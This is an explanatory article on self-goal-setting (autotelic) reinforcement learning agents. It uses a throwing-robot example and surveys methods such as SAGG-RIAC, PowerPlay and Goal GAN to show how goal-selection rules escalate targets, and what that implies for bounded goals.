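# How self-goal-setting reinforcement learning agents raise their own targets, and what that means for bounded goals

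## What it means for a learning agent to set its own goals

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which behaviour earns the most reward. In its best-known uses, a person decides beforehand what counts as success, such as winning a game of Go. Since the 2000s, a smaller line of research has built agents that choose their own targets. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) proposed calling these agents *autotelic*, from the Greek for "self" and "end", in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*. An autotelic agent generates, selects and pursues its own goals, and scores its own success.

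Most of these agents follow a rule, written by their designers, that replaces each goal they master with a harder one. Some language models that train on problems they write themselves now follow much the same rule. This matters to AI safety because one hope in that field is that an agent with a modest goal that it can finish will stop when it is done. An agent that can also choose its next goal may not stop.

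### Goals in reinforcement learning

A robot arm learning to throw a ball is an example of a reinforcement learning agent. At each step the arm is in a *state*, here the angles and speeds of its joints and the position of the ball. It takes an *action*, a command to its motors, and the world moves to a new state. The *reward* is a number the agent receives for that step. The *policy* is the rule that maps a state to an action, and is now usually a neural network. Learning means adjusting the policy so that the total reward grows. Training is divided into *episodes*, each of which is one throw, from the wind-up until the ball lands. The arm then returns to its starting position.

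Colas and colleagues define a goal in this setting as a compact description paired with a function that measures achievement. For the robot, the description could be the number 5, for 5 metres, and the function could return 1 if the ball lands within half a metre of the 5-metre mark and 0 otherwise. Both parts are necessary because 5 alone could also mean five throws, and the function alone would give the policy nothing to aim for. Some systems instead describe goals with images of the desired outcome, and others use sentences such as "grow any blue object".

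A *goal-conditioned policy* takes a description of the goal as an input alongside the state, so one agent can pursue many goals. Early systems trained a separate policy for every goal. Since 2015, systems have usually trained a single network for all goals, so practice on a 5-metre goal can help with a 6-metre one. The *goal space* is the set of all goals the agent can represent and therefore choose. In most of the systems that Colas and colleagues surveyed, an engineer fixed this set in advance, for example as every position inside a maze.

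An autotelic agent has a *goal generator*, which proposes the next goal, and a *solver*, which tries to achieve it. The generator can be a large neural network or a line of code that draws a random number. The agent observes its starting state, the generator draws a goal, and the policy pursues it for one episode. The agent then stores what happened, computes its own reward with the scoring function, and updates the policy. In adaptive systems, it also updates the rule for drawing goals.

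Whether an agent's goals count as its own depends partly on what one counts as part of the agent. Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, call an agent autotelic only if its goal generation is fully internal. Agent57, which plays Atari games, picks at the start of each episode how to weigh the game's score against a bonus for exploring, and Colas and colleagues point out that it becomes autotelic if one counts the picking mechanism as part of the agent. They also grade autotelic agents by how much the agent learns for itself. A simple one chooses among goals that an engineer has described and scored, while a more advanced one also learns the descriptions, the extent of the goal space and the scoring functions. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) still describes building agents that represent, generate, select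 and achieve their own goals as a major open challenge.

### A goal and the rule that picks the next one

A single goal is usually bounded. In *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Florensa, Held and colleagues (2018) used their Goal GAN system to teach simulated robots to reach chosen positions, and ended each episode when the agent arrived. The total reward for an episode is therefore 1 or 0, and its expected value is the probability that the agent arrives within the time limit, which cannot exceed 1. Similarly, if the goal is to throw a ball 5 metres, a policy that always succeeds gets no extra reward for throwing it a sixth metre or throwing a second ball.

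Some goals, however, can never be completed. Colas and colleagues describe goals defined by weights on several quantities, each of which the agent should make as large as it can. For example, no throw completes the goal "throw as far as possible."

The 5-metre throw is a *satiable goal*, meaning that the agent can fully meet it, after which it gives no reason for further action. A *set-point* is the value of a variable that a regulating system tries to reach and hold, like 20 °C on a thermostat. The thermostat never finishes, because the room cools again, but its target is still bounded, since at 20 °C the room needs no more heating and 25 °C is an error just as 15 °C is. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) similarly distinguishes transient goals, which guide an agent toward a specific target, from invariant goals, which it must maintain continuously. Some designs build the bound into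 the reward by rewarding the agent only for reducing a deficit.

The rule an agent uses to pick its next goal can lack a stopping point even when every goal it picks is satiable. *Target escalation* is the tendency of such a rule to replace a mastered goal with a harder one. *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents* (Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) describes this as the normal course of an autotelic agent's training, which moves from easier to harder goals and ends only when the agent has mastered every achievable skill.

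### A robot with a 30-metre limit

Some invented numbers make the difference between the levels easier to see. The robot hits its mark 95% of the time at any distance up to 5 metres and almost never beyond 7, and in between its success rate falls steeply. No amount of practice will let its motors throw the ball past 30 metres. The designers do not know that figure, and they let the generator name any distance from 0 to 50. Training runs in rounds of 100 throws. Suppose, too, that a throw extends the robot's reach only if its success rate at that distance is between 10% and 90%, and that each such throw adds 2 centimetres. (Real learning is much lumpier.)

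If the generator always sets the target at 5 metres, the robot hits about 95% of the time. Its aim at that distance may get steadier, but its range doesn't increase. If the designers fixed the distance at 20 metres instead, the robot would miss every time and learn just as little.

If the generator picks target distances at random, an average round has 10 throws at distances the robot nearly always hits and 86 at distances it nearly always misses. Only 4 are in the useful stretch between 5 and 7 metres, so the robot's reach grows by 8 centimetres. Florensa and colleagues likewise found that uniformly random goals worked very poorly for a simulated four-legged robot, because too many were infeasible or beyond the current policy.

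If the generator picks only distances that the robot hits between 10% and 90% of the time, nearly every throw lands in the useful stretch, and the robot's reach grows by 2 metres in one round. The robot is now reliable up to 7 metres, so the same rule picks distances between 7 and 9 metres. The table shows how far the robot can throw reliably, in metres.

| Rounds completed | Always 5 m | Random, 0 to 50 m | Hit rate of 10% to 90% |
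|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.1 | 7 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 5.4 | 15 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 25 |
| 13 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 30 |

On these assumptions, the random rule would also bring the robot to 30 metres, after about 313 rounds, but its targets never rise, averaging 25 metres in both the first round and the last. Targets escalate only under the 10–90 rule, which runs out of goals in the thirteenth round because the robot then hits every target up to 30 metres and none beyond.

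The 30-metre limit comes from the robot's motors, not from the rule. If an engineer fitted stronger motors, the target distance would start rising again with no change to the software, and would continue to 50 metres, where the designers' goal space ends. The rule fixes a range of success rates and adjusts the distance to keep the robot within it, with no instruction to go further. If a worn joint made the robot miss at 12 metres again, the targets would come back down. One could fairly call the 10–90 rule a regulator of difficulty, with the rising distance a side effect of the robot's continued improvement.

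Whether such a climb is "open-ended" depends on the observer. Sigaud and colleagues call a process open-ended for a given observer if, at any moment, it will later produce something that observer considers new, so a process with a finite number of distinct goals cannot qualify. They discuss a case similar to the robot's, in which an agent aims at higher and higher travelling speeds that converge on its top speed. It never repeats a target, so it meets the definition, but only for what they call a naive observer. The robot could do the same with targets of 29, 29.5 and 29.75 metres, and so on without end. An observer who treats targets as different only when they are at least a metre apart would count about thirty goals.

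If gusts push half the throws at 29 metres off the mark, however good the throw, the success rate there stays at 50%, and the 10–90 rule keeps selecting that distance after the robot has nothing left to learn from it. Colas and colleagues describe this as a general weakness of choosing goals of intermediate difficulty. One fix is to choose goals by learning progress, the recent change in the agent's competence, instead of by success rate. *Proximal Curriculum for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2023) offers another, scoring each task by *p* × (*p*\* − *p*), where *p* is the agent's current chance of success and *p*\* is the best chance any policy could have. At 29 metres in the wind, *p*\* is 0.5, so the score drops to zero once the robot reaches 50%. Past 30 metres, the score is zero from the start. But someone has to know or estimate *p*\*, and the robot's designers do not even know that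 its limit is 30 metres.

### Why designers want the target to rise

*Automatic Curriculum Learning For Deep RL* (Portelas, Colas and colleagues, 2020) defines an automatic curriculum as a mechanism that adapts training situations to the agent's capabilities. The designer uses rising difficulty as a means to good performance on a set of target tasks after a given amount of training. This works because an agent learns almost nothing from goals it always reaches or always misses.

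Many algorithms change the policy in proportion to the *advantage* of each attempt, which is its reward minus the average reward for that goal. A hit earns 1 and a miss earns 0, so if the robot hits or misses all ten throws, every reward equals the average and every advantage is 0. If it hits five of ten, each hit has an advantage of +0.5 and each miss −0.5, and the policy shifts toward the movements that came before the hits. For a success rate *p*, the variance of the reward is *p*(1 − *p*), which peaks at 0.25 when *p* is one half, falls to 0.09 at both 10% and 90%, and is under 0.05 at the robot's 95%.

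Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability*, call this variance *learnability*. Assuming that certain terms in the gradient are uncorrelated, they prove that the improvement from one small training step cannot exceed learnability times a second factor. High learnability therefore allows a large improvement but doesn't guarantee one. They give the example of a question about the result of a coin flip, which has the highest possible variance but teaches nothing. The bound is also looser for GRPO, a popular algorithm that divides the advantage by its standard deviation, although they note that several replications did better without the division.

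They then tested the idea on small language models learning mathematics. Before each training step, the model attempted every candidate question eight times, and the method kept the questions with the highest *p*(1 − *p*). Across five combinations of algorithm and dataset, final test accuracy rose by 1.6 to 2.7 percentage points. The models also passed the ordinary method's best score in 1.5 to 3.3 times fewer steps, so the gain was mostly speed. The method barely changed the performance of a model that had already been through heavy reinforcement learning, even though many questions were learnable.

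Other measurements on language models show the same pattern. In *SPEED-RL* (2025), models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters made 50 attempts at each of 1,000 training problems and never solved about 34% and 26% of them, respectively. In *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026), problems that the model had solved one to six times in eight gained 0.16 to 0.18 by its next visit, compared with 0.05 and 0.02 at the ends of the scale. The same experiments found that credit for a solved problem improved the model on that problem but not on neighbouring ones, which is inconvenient for curricula. The throwing robot can raise its target only because practice at 6 metres helps at 8. Florensa and colleagues explicitly assume that training on some goals gives the policy a start on nearby ones. Where that assumption fails, the band of useful goals does not move up to harder ones.

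A well-known exception to "always failing teaches nothing" is to treat the result the agent reached as if it had been the goal. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) uses the example of a hockey player whose shot misses the net on the right. The same shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right, so the algorithm replays the episode with a different goal and learns from the miss. A throw aimed at 20 metres that lands at 6 counts as a successful 6-metre throw, so the random rule wastes much less than the table suggests. The substitute goals also tend to get harder as the agent improves, because they come from whatever it currently achieves.

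A fixed list of problems can also limit how much a model learns. When the models of Foster and colleagues approached 95% accuracy on the training questions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the method could no longer find enough learnable ones, and the experimenters had to double the pool of candidates it searched. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) gets more out of old problems by starting training from the openings of failed attempts. Foster and colleagues instead suggest, as future work, using learnability to generate new problems at the right difficulty.

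## Before 2017: regulators, maximisers and robots that follow their own progress

Since the early 1990s, researchers have built programs and robots that set themselves suitable problems, at first on a small scale. Their designs draw on two older ideas about what drives behaviour. One is that an organism or machine acts to return some quantity to its proper level. The other is that it acts to get as much of some quantity as it can.

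### The homeostat and the heterostat

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, built the best-known regulating machine, the homeostat, in 1948. It had four connected units, each with a pivoting magnet on top. Each unit sent out a current in proportion to how far its magnet had swung from the centre, and the combined currents pushed every magnet. With some settings the currents brought the magnets back to the centre, and with others they drove the magnets to the ends of their range. When a magnet strayed past a limit, a switch in its unit moved to another of 25 random settings, and kept moving until the magnets settled. The four switches allowed 390,625 combinations.

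In *Design for a Brain* (1952), Ashby treated the homeostat as a model of how animals adapt. An animal has to keep a few variables, such as temperature and blood sugar, within limits. It changes its behaviour when one of them leaves the safe range, and once all are in range it has no reason to change anything. The neurophysiologist Grey Walter compared the machine to a cat by the fire, which stirs only when something disturbs it.

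A. Harry Klopf, who worked for the US Air Force, thought this was the wrong model of the brain. In *Brain Function and Adaptive Systems* (1972), he contrasted homeostasis, a steady state, with *heterostasis*, a maximal condition. He called a system that works toward a maximal condition a heterostat, and proposed that single neurons are heterostats that maximise excitation and minimise inhibition. If more excitation follows soon after a neuron fires, the connections that helped it fire grow stronger, making it more likely to fire in the same circumstances again.

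Even Klopf's maximisers had an upper limit. According to a 1983 review of his 1982 book, *The Hedonistic Neuron*, he held that neurons pursue excitation only within limits that normally prevent an epileptic seizure.

Klopf's theory led fairly directly to modern reinforcement learning. In the late 1970s the Air Force funded a project to examine it at the University of Massachusetts, where Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton worked together. Barto and Sutton (1981) reported the results to the Air Force in *Goal Seeking Components for Adaptive Intelligence*. They kept Klopf's central idea of a learning system that adapts its behaviour to maximise a special signal from its environment. The field now calls this signal reward.

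Whether a reward-maximising agent is insatiable depends on whether its reward has a maximum that it can reach. If the reward is the negative of the gap between a room's temperature and 20 °C, its maximum is zero, and an agent that maximises it behaves like a thermostat. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* applies the same idea to animals, with rewards for moving bodily variables toward their set-points.

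### People who raise their own standards

Psychologists found the same contrast in how people set goals. In the 1930s Kurt Lewin and his students measured the *level of aspiration*, the result a person aims for on the next attempt, knowing how the last one went. In a typical experiment, a participant might throw rings at a peg and, after each round, name the score they would try for next. Most people raised the target after a success and lowered it after a failure, and usually kept it a little above their last result.

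Lewin's explanation was that harder targets are more satisfying to reach, but people are less likely to reach them, so the most attractive target is of intermediate difficulty. John Atkinson turned a version of this into a formula in 1957. He took the satisfaction of success to be 1 − *p*, where *p* is the person's estimate of their chance of succeeding, so a task's attractiveness is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*). Foster and colleagues use the same expression for learnability.

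The psychologist Albert Bandura argued that people do more than correct errors as a thermostat does. If feedback alone motivated people, they would compare their performance with a standard, work to close the gap, and stop on reaching the standard. In his account, people first create a gap by adopting a standard they do not yet meet, which he called *discrepancy production*, and then use feedback to close it. People who are confident in their abilities generally then adopt a higher standard, which creates a new gap. Others doubt that they could manage the same effort again and settle for less, so escalation is common in people but not automatic.

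Control theorists such as Jeffrey Vancouver reply that a second regulator can produce the gaps. Suppose a runner has a set-point for how much her time should improve each month. She then closes a gap at this higher level by choosing a faster target for her next race. The throwing robot's 10–90 rule works the same way, regulating the hit rate by changing the distance. But this doesn't explain where the higher set-point comes from. *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* (2026), a review of current theories, ends the regress of set-points by putting a single intrinsic objective above all drives and goals. The candidates it reviews include gaining information and *empowerment*, roughly how much an agent's actions can affect what it will later perceive. In a robot, the designer chooses the objective.

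### Kinds of intrinsic motivation

Psychologists call a motivation *intrinsic* when a person does something for its own sake and *extrinsic* when they do it for a separate outcome. In *What is Intrinsic Motivation?*, Oudeyer and Kaplan (2007) brought together psychological theories of intrinsic motivation and classified ways to build it into machines. They carried over Klopf's contrast by distinguishing homeostatic from heterostatic motivation. According to *Boredom-Driven Curious Learning by Homeo-Heterostatic Value Gradients*, a homeostatic motivation makes a system compensate for disturbances until it reaches equilibrium, while a heterostatic motivation makes the system disturb its own equilibrium.

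Intrinsic motivation can be homeostatic as well as heterostatic. Psychologists in the 1950s had already run into trouble explaining exploration as a drive like hunger, and Robert White objected in 1959 that exploring does not restore anything the body lacks. But in a follow-up, *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, Oudeyer and Kaplan also counted as intrinsic a preference for familiar, predictable situations, which would keep a robot where nothing surprises it. They linked this preference to a kind of mental homeostasis.

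They also separated *knowledge-based* motivation, which depends on how well the agent predicts what will happen, from *competence-based* motivation, which depends on how well it reaches goals it has set itself. A robot could predict perfectly that a cup will fall off the table and still be unable to catch it. Colas and colleagues call only competence-based agents *autotelic*, because knowledge-based ones need not represent any goals. The word comes from Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi, who studied painters, rock climbers and others absorbed in activities that brought them no outside reward.

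In the follow-up, Oudeyer and Kaplan wrote each motivation as a formula for reward. The five formulas in the table show how much the choice matters. The error is the distance between what the agent predicted and what happened, and the shortfall is the distance between its goal and what it achieved.

| Motivation | Reward is proportional to | Where it leads the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Error | Whatever it predicts worst, including pure noise |
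| Familiarity | 1 ÷ error | Whatever it already predicts well |
| Learning progress | Fall in error | Whatever it is getting better at predicting |
| Incompetence | Shortfall | The goals it is worst at, including impossible ones |
| Competence progress | Fall in shortfall | The goals it is getting better at |

A rule that prefers hard goals would therefore make the throwing robot aim for 50 metres. Oudeyer and Kaplan considered using two thresholds to define a band of suitable difficulty, like the 10–90 rule, but thought these fragile because somebody has to tune them. Measuring progress avoids the need for these thresholds, since the robot makes no progress on easy or impossible goals.

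### Schmidhuber's reward for improvement

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist, proposed the first formal version of learning progress in 1991. As Oudeyer and Kaplan present it, his reward takes five steps:

1. The agent predicts what will happen next.
2. It observes what does happen and computes its error, *E*.
3. It updates its predictor with what it has just seen.
4. It predicts the same event again with the updated predictor and computes the new error, *E′*.
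5. It receives the reward *r* = *E* − *E′*.

Suppose a robot watches a ball roll down a ramp and predicts where it will stop. Its first prediction is 8 centimetres off. After the robot updates its model, its prediction for the same roll would have been 5 off, so the reward is 3. On later rolls the error falls from 5 to 3 and from 3 to 2, then stays at 2, which is as precise as the robot's camera allows. The rewards are 3, 2, 1 and 0, which add up to 6, the first error minus the last. The total could never have exceeded 8, however long the robot watched.

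The ball is thus a satiable source of reward, and the robot does better to look for something else it can learn to predict. Its motivation is heterostatic, although each source of reward runs out. Its curiosity as a whole ends only if there is nothing left in the world that it can learn.

Noise can keep this reward from dying away. Suppose the robot now watches a lamp whose brightness jumps at random between 0 and 100, and each update moves its prediction a tenth of the way toward the latest value. It predicts 50, sees 100, and is off by 50. The updated prediction is 55, which is off by 45, so the robot gets a reward of 5 although it has learned nothing about the lamp. It keeps getting about the same reward for each new value indefinitely. The reward dies away only if the updates get smaller as the robot gains experience.

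A later measure compares average errors over longer periods, which removes most of this effect because the average error on a random lamp stays the same from week to week. The comparison must also be between similar situations. Oudeyer and Kaplan describe a robot that first tries to predict how a leaf will move in the wind and then turns to a white wall. Its error drops sharply only because the wall is easier to predict.

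Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, therefore programmed a robot dog to group similar situations into regions and track its error in each region separately. They put it on a baby's play mat with objects it could bite or hit. Without being told what order to try them in, the robot spent its time first on situations that were easy to learn and then on harder ones, and avoided those where it could learn nothing.

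### PowerPlay and the simplest unsolved problem

Schmidhuber returned to self-made problems twenty years later with *POWERPLAY* (2011), a framework in which a program invents its own tasks one at a time. The program searches through pairs of a candidate task and a candidate change to the solver. It accepts the first pair for which the current solver fails at the task, while the changed solver succeeds at it and provably still solves every earlier task. The search starts with the pairs that take the least computing time and memory, given what the solver can already do, so it finds the simplest problem that the current solver can't yet solve.

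The throwing robot can illustrate the three conditions. Say it already hits every target from 1 to 5 metres.

- The candidate "hit 4.5 metres, with no change" fails, because the robot can already do it.
- The candidate "hit 5.5 metres, by swinging faster" produces the new throw, but it also makes the robot overshoot at 2 metres, so the program rejects it.
- The candidate "hit 5.5 metres, by swinging faster only for targets beyond 5 metres" meets all three conditions. The changed solver replaces the old one, and 5.5 metres joins the list of tasks that every later change must preserve.

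A solver that has learned to hit 5.5 metres usually hits 5.51 as well, and a task that the solver already handles does not count as new. The program therefore usually can't count tasks at 5.51 or 5.52 metres as new. It has to find tasks that the solver's existing skills don't generalise to, which Schmidhuber describes as continually breaking the solver's generalisation abilities.

The list of old tasks keeps growing, so after a thousand accepted tasks each new change has to preserve a thousand skills, and showing that it does may take a lot of computation. The conditions also do not require a task to be useful to anyone, though Schmidhuber argues that a parallel search can draw on the growing repertoire to solve problems that people pose. The loop ends only when the search can no longer find an unsolved problem that is solvable.

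### SAGG-RIAC: choosing goals by progress

The robot dog's curiosity was knowledge-based, and the method had trouble with complicated bodies. Baranes and Oudeyer (2013) report in *Active Learning of Inverse Models with Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration in Robots* that a refined version worked well only with up to about nine or ten dimensions of movement. It also spent time on the wrong kind of variety, such as ten ways to push a ball forward instead of pushing it in ten directions.

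Baranes and Oudeyer's remedy, SAGG-RIAC (Self-Adaptive Goal Generation – Robust Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity), moves the curiosity from movements to goals. An arm with 15 joints has 15 angles to control, but the position of its hand on a flat surface takes only two numbers. The robot picks a position, tries to get its hand there, and learns whatever movements this requires. The algorithm repeats the following loop:

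1. It chooses a goal. In 70% of cases it picks a region of the goal space with a probability that rises with the region's *interest* and then a random goal inside it. In 20% of cases it picks a random goal from the whole space. In the remaining 10% it picks a region by interest and then a goal close to the one where the robot has done worst.
2. The robot tries to reach the goal with what it has learned so far, and experiments with small random movements when that does not work. It gives up after a time limit.
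3. The algorithm scores the robot's *competence* on that goal, with 0 for reaching it and a lower, negative number the further away the robot ended up. It can also record the place the robot did reach as a goal achieved, a trick that *Hindsight Experience Replay* later applied to neural networks.
4. It updates the interest of the region.
5. Once a region has collected a set number of goals (50 in the first experiment), the algorithm cuts it in two. It tries several random cuts and prefers those that separate areas of high interest from areas of low interest.

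Interest depends on the last ζ (zeta) goals the robot tried in a region. The algorithm adds up the competence scores in the older half and in the newer half and computes

interest = | sum of older half − sum of newer half | ÷ ζ.

The vertical bars take the absolute value, so a fall in competence raises interest as much as a rise of the same size. Baranes and Oudeyer chose this deliberately. If a robot gets worse at something it once did well, for instance because a part has broken, it should go back and check whether it can recover the skill.

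### A worked example with three regions

This example uses the throwing robot again, with goals from 0 to 50 metres and a physical limit of 30. To keep the arithmetic simple, a hit counts as 1 and a miss as 0, and ζ is 20, so each half of the window has ten throws. The algorithm has already split the goal space into several regions. Three matter at first: 0 to 5 metres, which the robot has mastered; 5 to 10 metres, where it is improving; and 30 to 50 metres, which is impossible. The last three rows of the table come from later in training.

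| Region | Hits in older ten | Hits in newer ten | Change ÷ 20 | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 m, mastered | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 5–10 m, improving | 3 | 7 | +0.20 | 0.20 |
| 30–50 m, impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *Later:* 5–10 m, mastered | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| *Later:* 10–15 m, improving | 2 | 7 | +0.25 | 0.25 |
| *Later still:* 0–5 m, partly forgotten | 10 | 4 | −0.30 | 0.30 |

At the start, only the region from 5 to 10 metres has any interest, so it gets all of the 80% of goals that depend on interest. It also covers a tenth of the goal space, so it gets a tenth of the 20% chosen at random, for a total of 82 throws in every hundred. The impossible region gets 8 and the mastered one gets 2.

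Once the robot hits every target between 5 and 10 metres, interest there falls to zero. By then its longer throws have begun to land between 10 and 15 metres, so it starts to make progress in that region and moves the 82 throws there. As under the 10–90 rule, the target has gone up even though the robot has no built-in preference for longer throws.

Later the robot partly loses its short throws, perhaps because practice at long range has disturbed them. Interest is now 0.30 in the region from 0 to 5 metres and 0.25 in the region from 10 to 15, so they get 55% and 45% of the interest-driven goals. Without the absolute-value bars, the forgotten region would score −0.30, the lowest of all. The algorithm subtracts the lowest interest from every region's interest before computing probabilities, so the forgotten region would get none of those goals, and relearning would depend on random throws.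 Even with the bars, the robot needs random throws to detect the loss. At 2 throws in every hundred, it takes about 500 throws to fill the newer half of the window.

When outcomes are noisy, taking absolute values makes random variation register as progress. Suppose gusts of wind make every throw in some region a coin flip. The number of hits in two sets of ten throws then differs by about 1.8 on average, which gives an interest of roughly 0.09 in a region where the robot has nothing to learn. That is almost half the interest of the region where it was really improving. With a window of 200 throws instead of 20, the figure drops to about 0.03, but the algorithm takes longer to notice real progress. Learning progress therefore resists the coin-flip problem much better than a fixed band of success rates does, but it isn't immune.

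Once the robot has mastered everything up to 30 metres, interest is zero everywhere and the probability formula would divide zero by zero, so an engineer would have to decide what happens then. The random 20% of goals would continue, and if someone fitted stronger motors, those throws would reveal new regions to improve in.

### Experiments with arms, a walking robot and a fishing rod

Baranes and Oudeyer first tested the algorithm on a simulated arm with 15 joints. Goals could lie anywhere in an area more than nine times as large as the area the hand could reach, and the algorithm had no information about where the limit was. In a run of 30,000 small movements, the robot's first goals were close to the hand's resting position, and then for a while almost all of its goals were out of reach.

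This detour was a side effect of the absolute value. Some large regions included a small reachable area where the robot had already done well, so their average competence started high and then dropped as failures accumulated, and the algorithm counted the drop as interest. The failures also helped the algorithm separate the reachable space from the rest. Afterwards, most goals stayed within the arm's reach and spread from the resting position to the awkward places near the arm's base.

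Baranes and Oudeyer compared four ways of exploring, with 15 runs of each, and tested how close the hand came to 100 reachable positions. Two methods chose goals, one by interest and one at random, and the other two chose movements, one by curiosity and one at random. When nearly all the goals were reachable, both goal-based methods did much better than both movement-based ones, and choosing goals by interest was faster and ended up more accurate than choosing them at random.

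Choosing goals by interest had a larger advantage when most goals were impossible. With a goal space 100 times the size of the reachable area, SAGG-RIAC was the only method that learned efficiently, because most randomly chosen goals were unreachable. But at 400 and 900 times, it did worse than plain random movement. Baranes and Oudeyer concluded that a person still has to set at least approximate limits on the goal space. *Constraining the Size Growth of the Task Space* (2011) used human demonstrations for the same purpose, as its full title indicates.

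Two further simulations used robots whose reach is hard to work out in advance. One was a four-legged robot with 12 motors, controlled through 24 parameters, and its goals were final positions and orientations. The goal space was more than 25 times larger than the region the robot could reach. After 10,000 trials, SAGG-RIAC had covered almost twice the distance forwards and backwards that the other methods had, and up to three times the distance sideways, which was harder for that body.

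The other robot had to drop the float of a fishing rod at chosen points on the water. Because the line is flexible, small changes in the swing can move the float a long way. SAGG-RIAC was significantly more accurate than random movement after 1,000 successful casts. After 6,000, its error rose slightly for a time because the robot had found new ways to reach points it had already mastered, and the old and new movements interfered with each other until it had practised the new ones.

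Finally, they ran the algorithm on a physical arm with eight joints and cheap motors whose movements were off by 20% on average. It found the limits of the arm's reach after 57 goals and kept to the reachable area for the rest of the 10,000 movements. They demonstrated this on only one robot and did not compare the algorithm with other methods.

The sideways steps are the best evidence that following progress leads robots to skills they would not find by chance. But an engineer had chosen the two or three dimensions of every goal space here, and the robots could not enlarge the space in which they raised their targets.

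### Goal exploration processes

SAGG-RIAC became a model for a family of algorithms called *intrinsically motivated goal exploration processes*. *Goal Exploration Processes* describes how the original ones work. The robot first tries some random movements and stores each with its outcome. It then repeatedly picks an outcome as its goal, looks up the stored movements whose outcomes came closest, changes them slightly at random, tries the result, and stores what happened. Each attempt can produce an outcome the robot has never seen, which can then become a goal. With such methods, robots have learned nested tool use, in which they use one tool to get hold of another.

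The goals get harder because of the rule for picking them, not because of the cycle itself. A robot that picks outcomes at random will spend much of its time on things it can already do. Learning progress is one rule that makes the goals harder, and researchers have since applied it to agents that use language models.

Colas and colleagues point out that algorithms relying on a memory of past movements often generalise poorly, and that they don't work well on rich input such as camera images unless an engineer first reduces it to a few meaningful numbers. A neural network trained on many goals at once can take in images directly, but it needs far more practice, which makes the choice of what to practise more important.

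## 2017 to 2021: agents that choose goals at the edge of their ability

From 2017, researchers gave neural-network agents four main kinds of rules for choosing their own practice goals. Some are based on how often the agent succeeds, and others reward a second agent for finding tasks the first one has trouble with. A third kind favours outcomes the agent rarely reaches, and a fourth follows learning progress across groups of goals. Goals tend to get harder under all four, but why they get harder and what makes them stop depend on the rule.

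### Goals the agent reaches some of the time

The throwing robot's 10–90 rule is the one that Florensa and colleagues used in Goal GAN. If *R*(*g*) is the agent's chance of reaching goal *g* within the time limit, then *g* is of intermediate difficulty when

0.1 ≤ *R*(*g*) ≤ 0.9.

The lower limit excludes goals the agent has almost no chance of reaching, and the upper limit keeps the algorithm from returning to a few goals the agent has already mastered.

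The algorithm also has to produce new goals inside the band. For this it uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks that learn by competing with each other. It repeats five steps:

1. The generator network turns random numbers into goals. These make up two thirds of the practice goals, and the other third comes from a store of earlier goals, so that the agent does not forget them.
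2. The agent practises on all of these goals.
3. The algorithm works out how often the agent reached each goal, and labels the goal 1 if that rate is inside the band and 0 if it is not.
4. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell goals labelled 1 from all other goals, including those the generator has just made up.
5. The generator changes its output so that the discriminator mistakes its goals for goals labelled 1.

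The main experiment used a four-legged robot with eight joints in a U-shaped maze. The robot received a reward only when the centre of its body came within half a metre of the goal. As it improved, the goals moved along the maze, and it learned faster than with the paper's version of SAGG-RIAC. Only about 20% of the generated goals were inside the target difficulty band at any time. In a simpler test, a single point had to learn to reach every position in a maze with several paths. Its average success rate rose from 1.4% after the first iteration to 53% after 10, 78% after 30 and 98% after 100.

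The exact limits of the band make little difference because the agent tries most goals no more than four times. The measured success rate is usually 0, 1 or between 0.25 and 0.75, so any lower limit below 0.25 and any upper limit above 0.75 give nearly the same labels. In practice, a goal counts as intermediate if the agent has reached it at least once and missed it at least once.

This makes the labels noisy. An agent that reaches a goal 95% of the time has about a 19% chance of missing at least once in four attempts, and the algorithm will then send it back to a goal it has mastered.

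### Goals at every level of difficulty

In *Automated Curricula Through Setter-Solver Interactions* (2019), Racanière, Lampinen and colleagues dropped the band and used goals across the whole range of difficulty. In their system, a setter generates goals, a solver tries to reach them, and a judge network learns to predict the solver's chance of success. Before each episode, the system draws a number *f* between 0 and 1, and the setter must generate a goal that the solver would currently reach with probability *f*. For the throwing robot, *f* = 0.5 might mean 6 metres early in training and 16 metres later, so the targets rise at every level of *f* below 1.

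The setter, *S*, turns *f* and some random numbers *z* into a goal. It learns by minimising the sum of three losses:

- **Validity**, −log *p*(*S*⁻¹(*g* + ξ, *f*)), where *g* is a goal the solver has achieved and ξ is a little noise. This is low when the setter is likely to produce goals like those the solver has achieved, including ones it achieved by accident.
- **Feasibility**, (*J*(*S*(*z*, *f*)) − σ⁻¹(*f*))². Here *J* is the judge's estimate in log-odds, and σ⁻¹ converts *f* to the same scale. If the setter needs a goal with a 50% chance of success and the judge puts its proposal at 90%, the loss is (2.2 − 0)², or about 4.8.
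- **Coverage**, log *p*(*S*(*z*, *f*)), which is low when the setter spreads its goals widely.

Racanière and colleagues tested the system in a simulated room with furniture and coloured objects. Each goal was a colour, or a pair of colours, that the solver had to bring to the centre of its view. Some goal colours were not in the room, and the solver learned to make them by mixing colours. To see green, for example, it could carry a yellow object to a blue one and look at where they met.

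The setter worked without some of the losses when the goals were single colours. When the goals were pairs of colours, which are harder to achieve, removing any of the three losses made the solver substantially worse. Goal GAN matched the system on a simple task of moving to a location but did worse on colours, where its goals tended to be too easy. That comparison used three runs per method and a version of Goal GAN that Racanière and colleagues had adapted to their training set-up.

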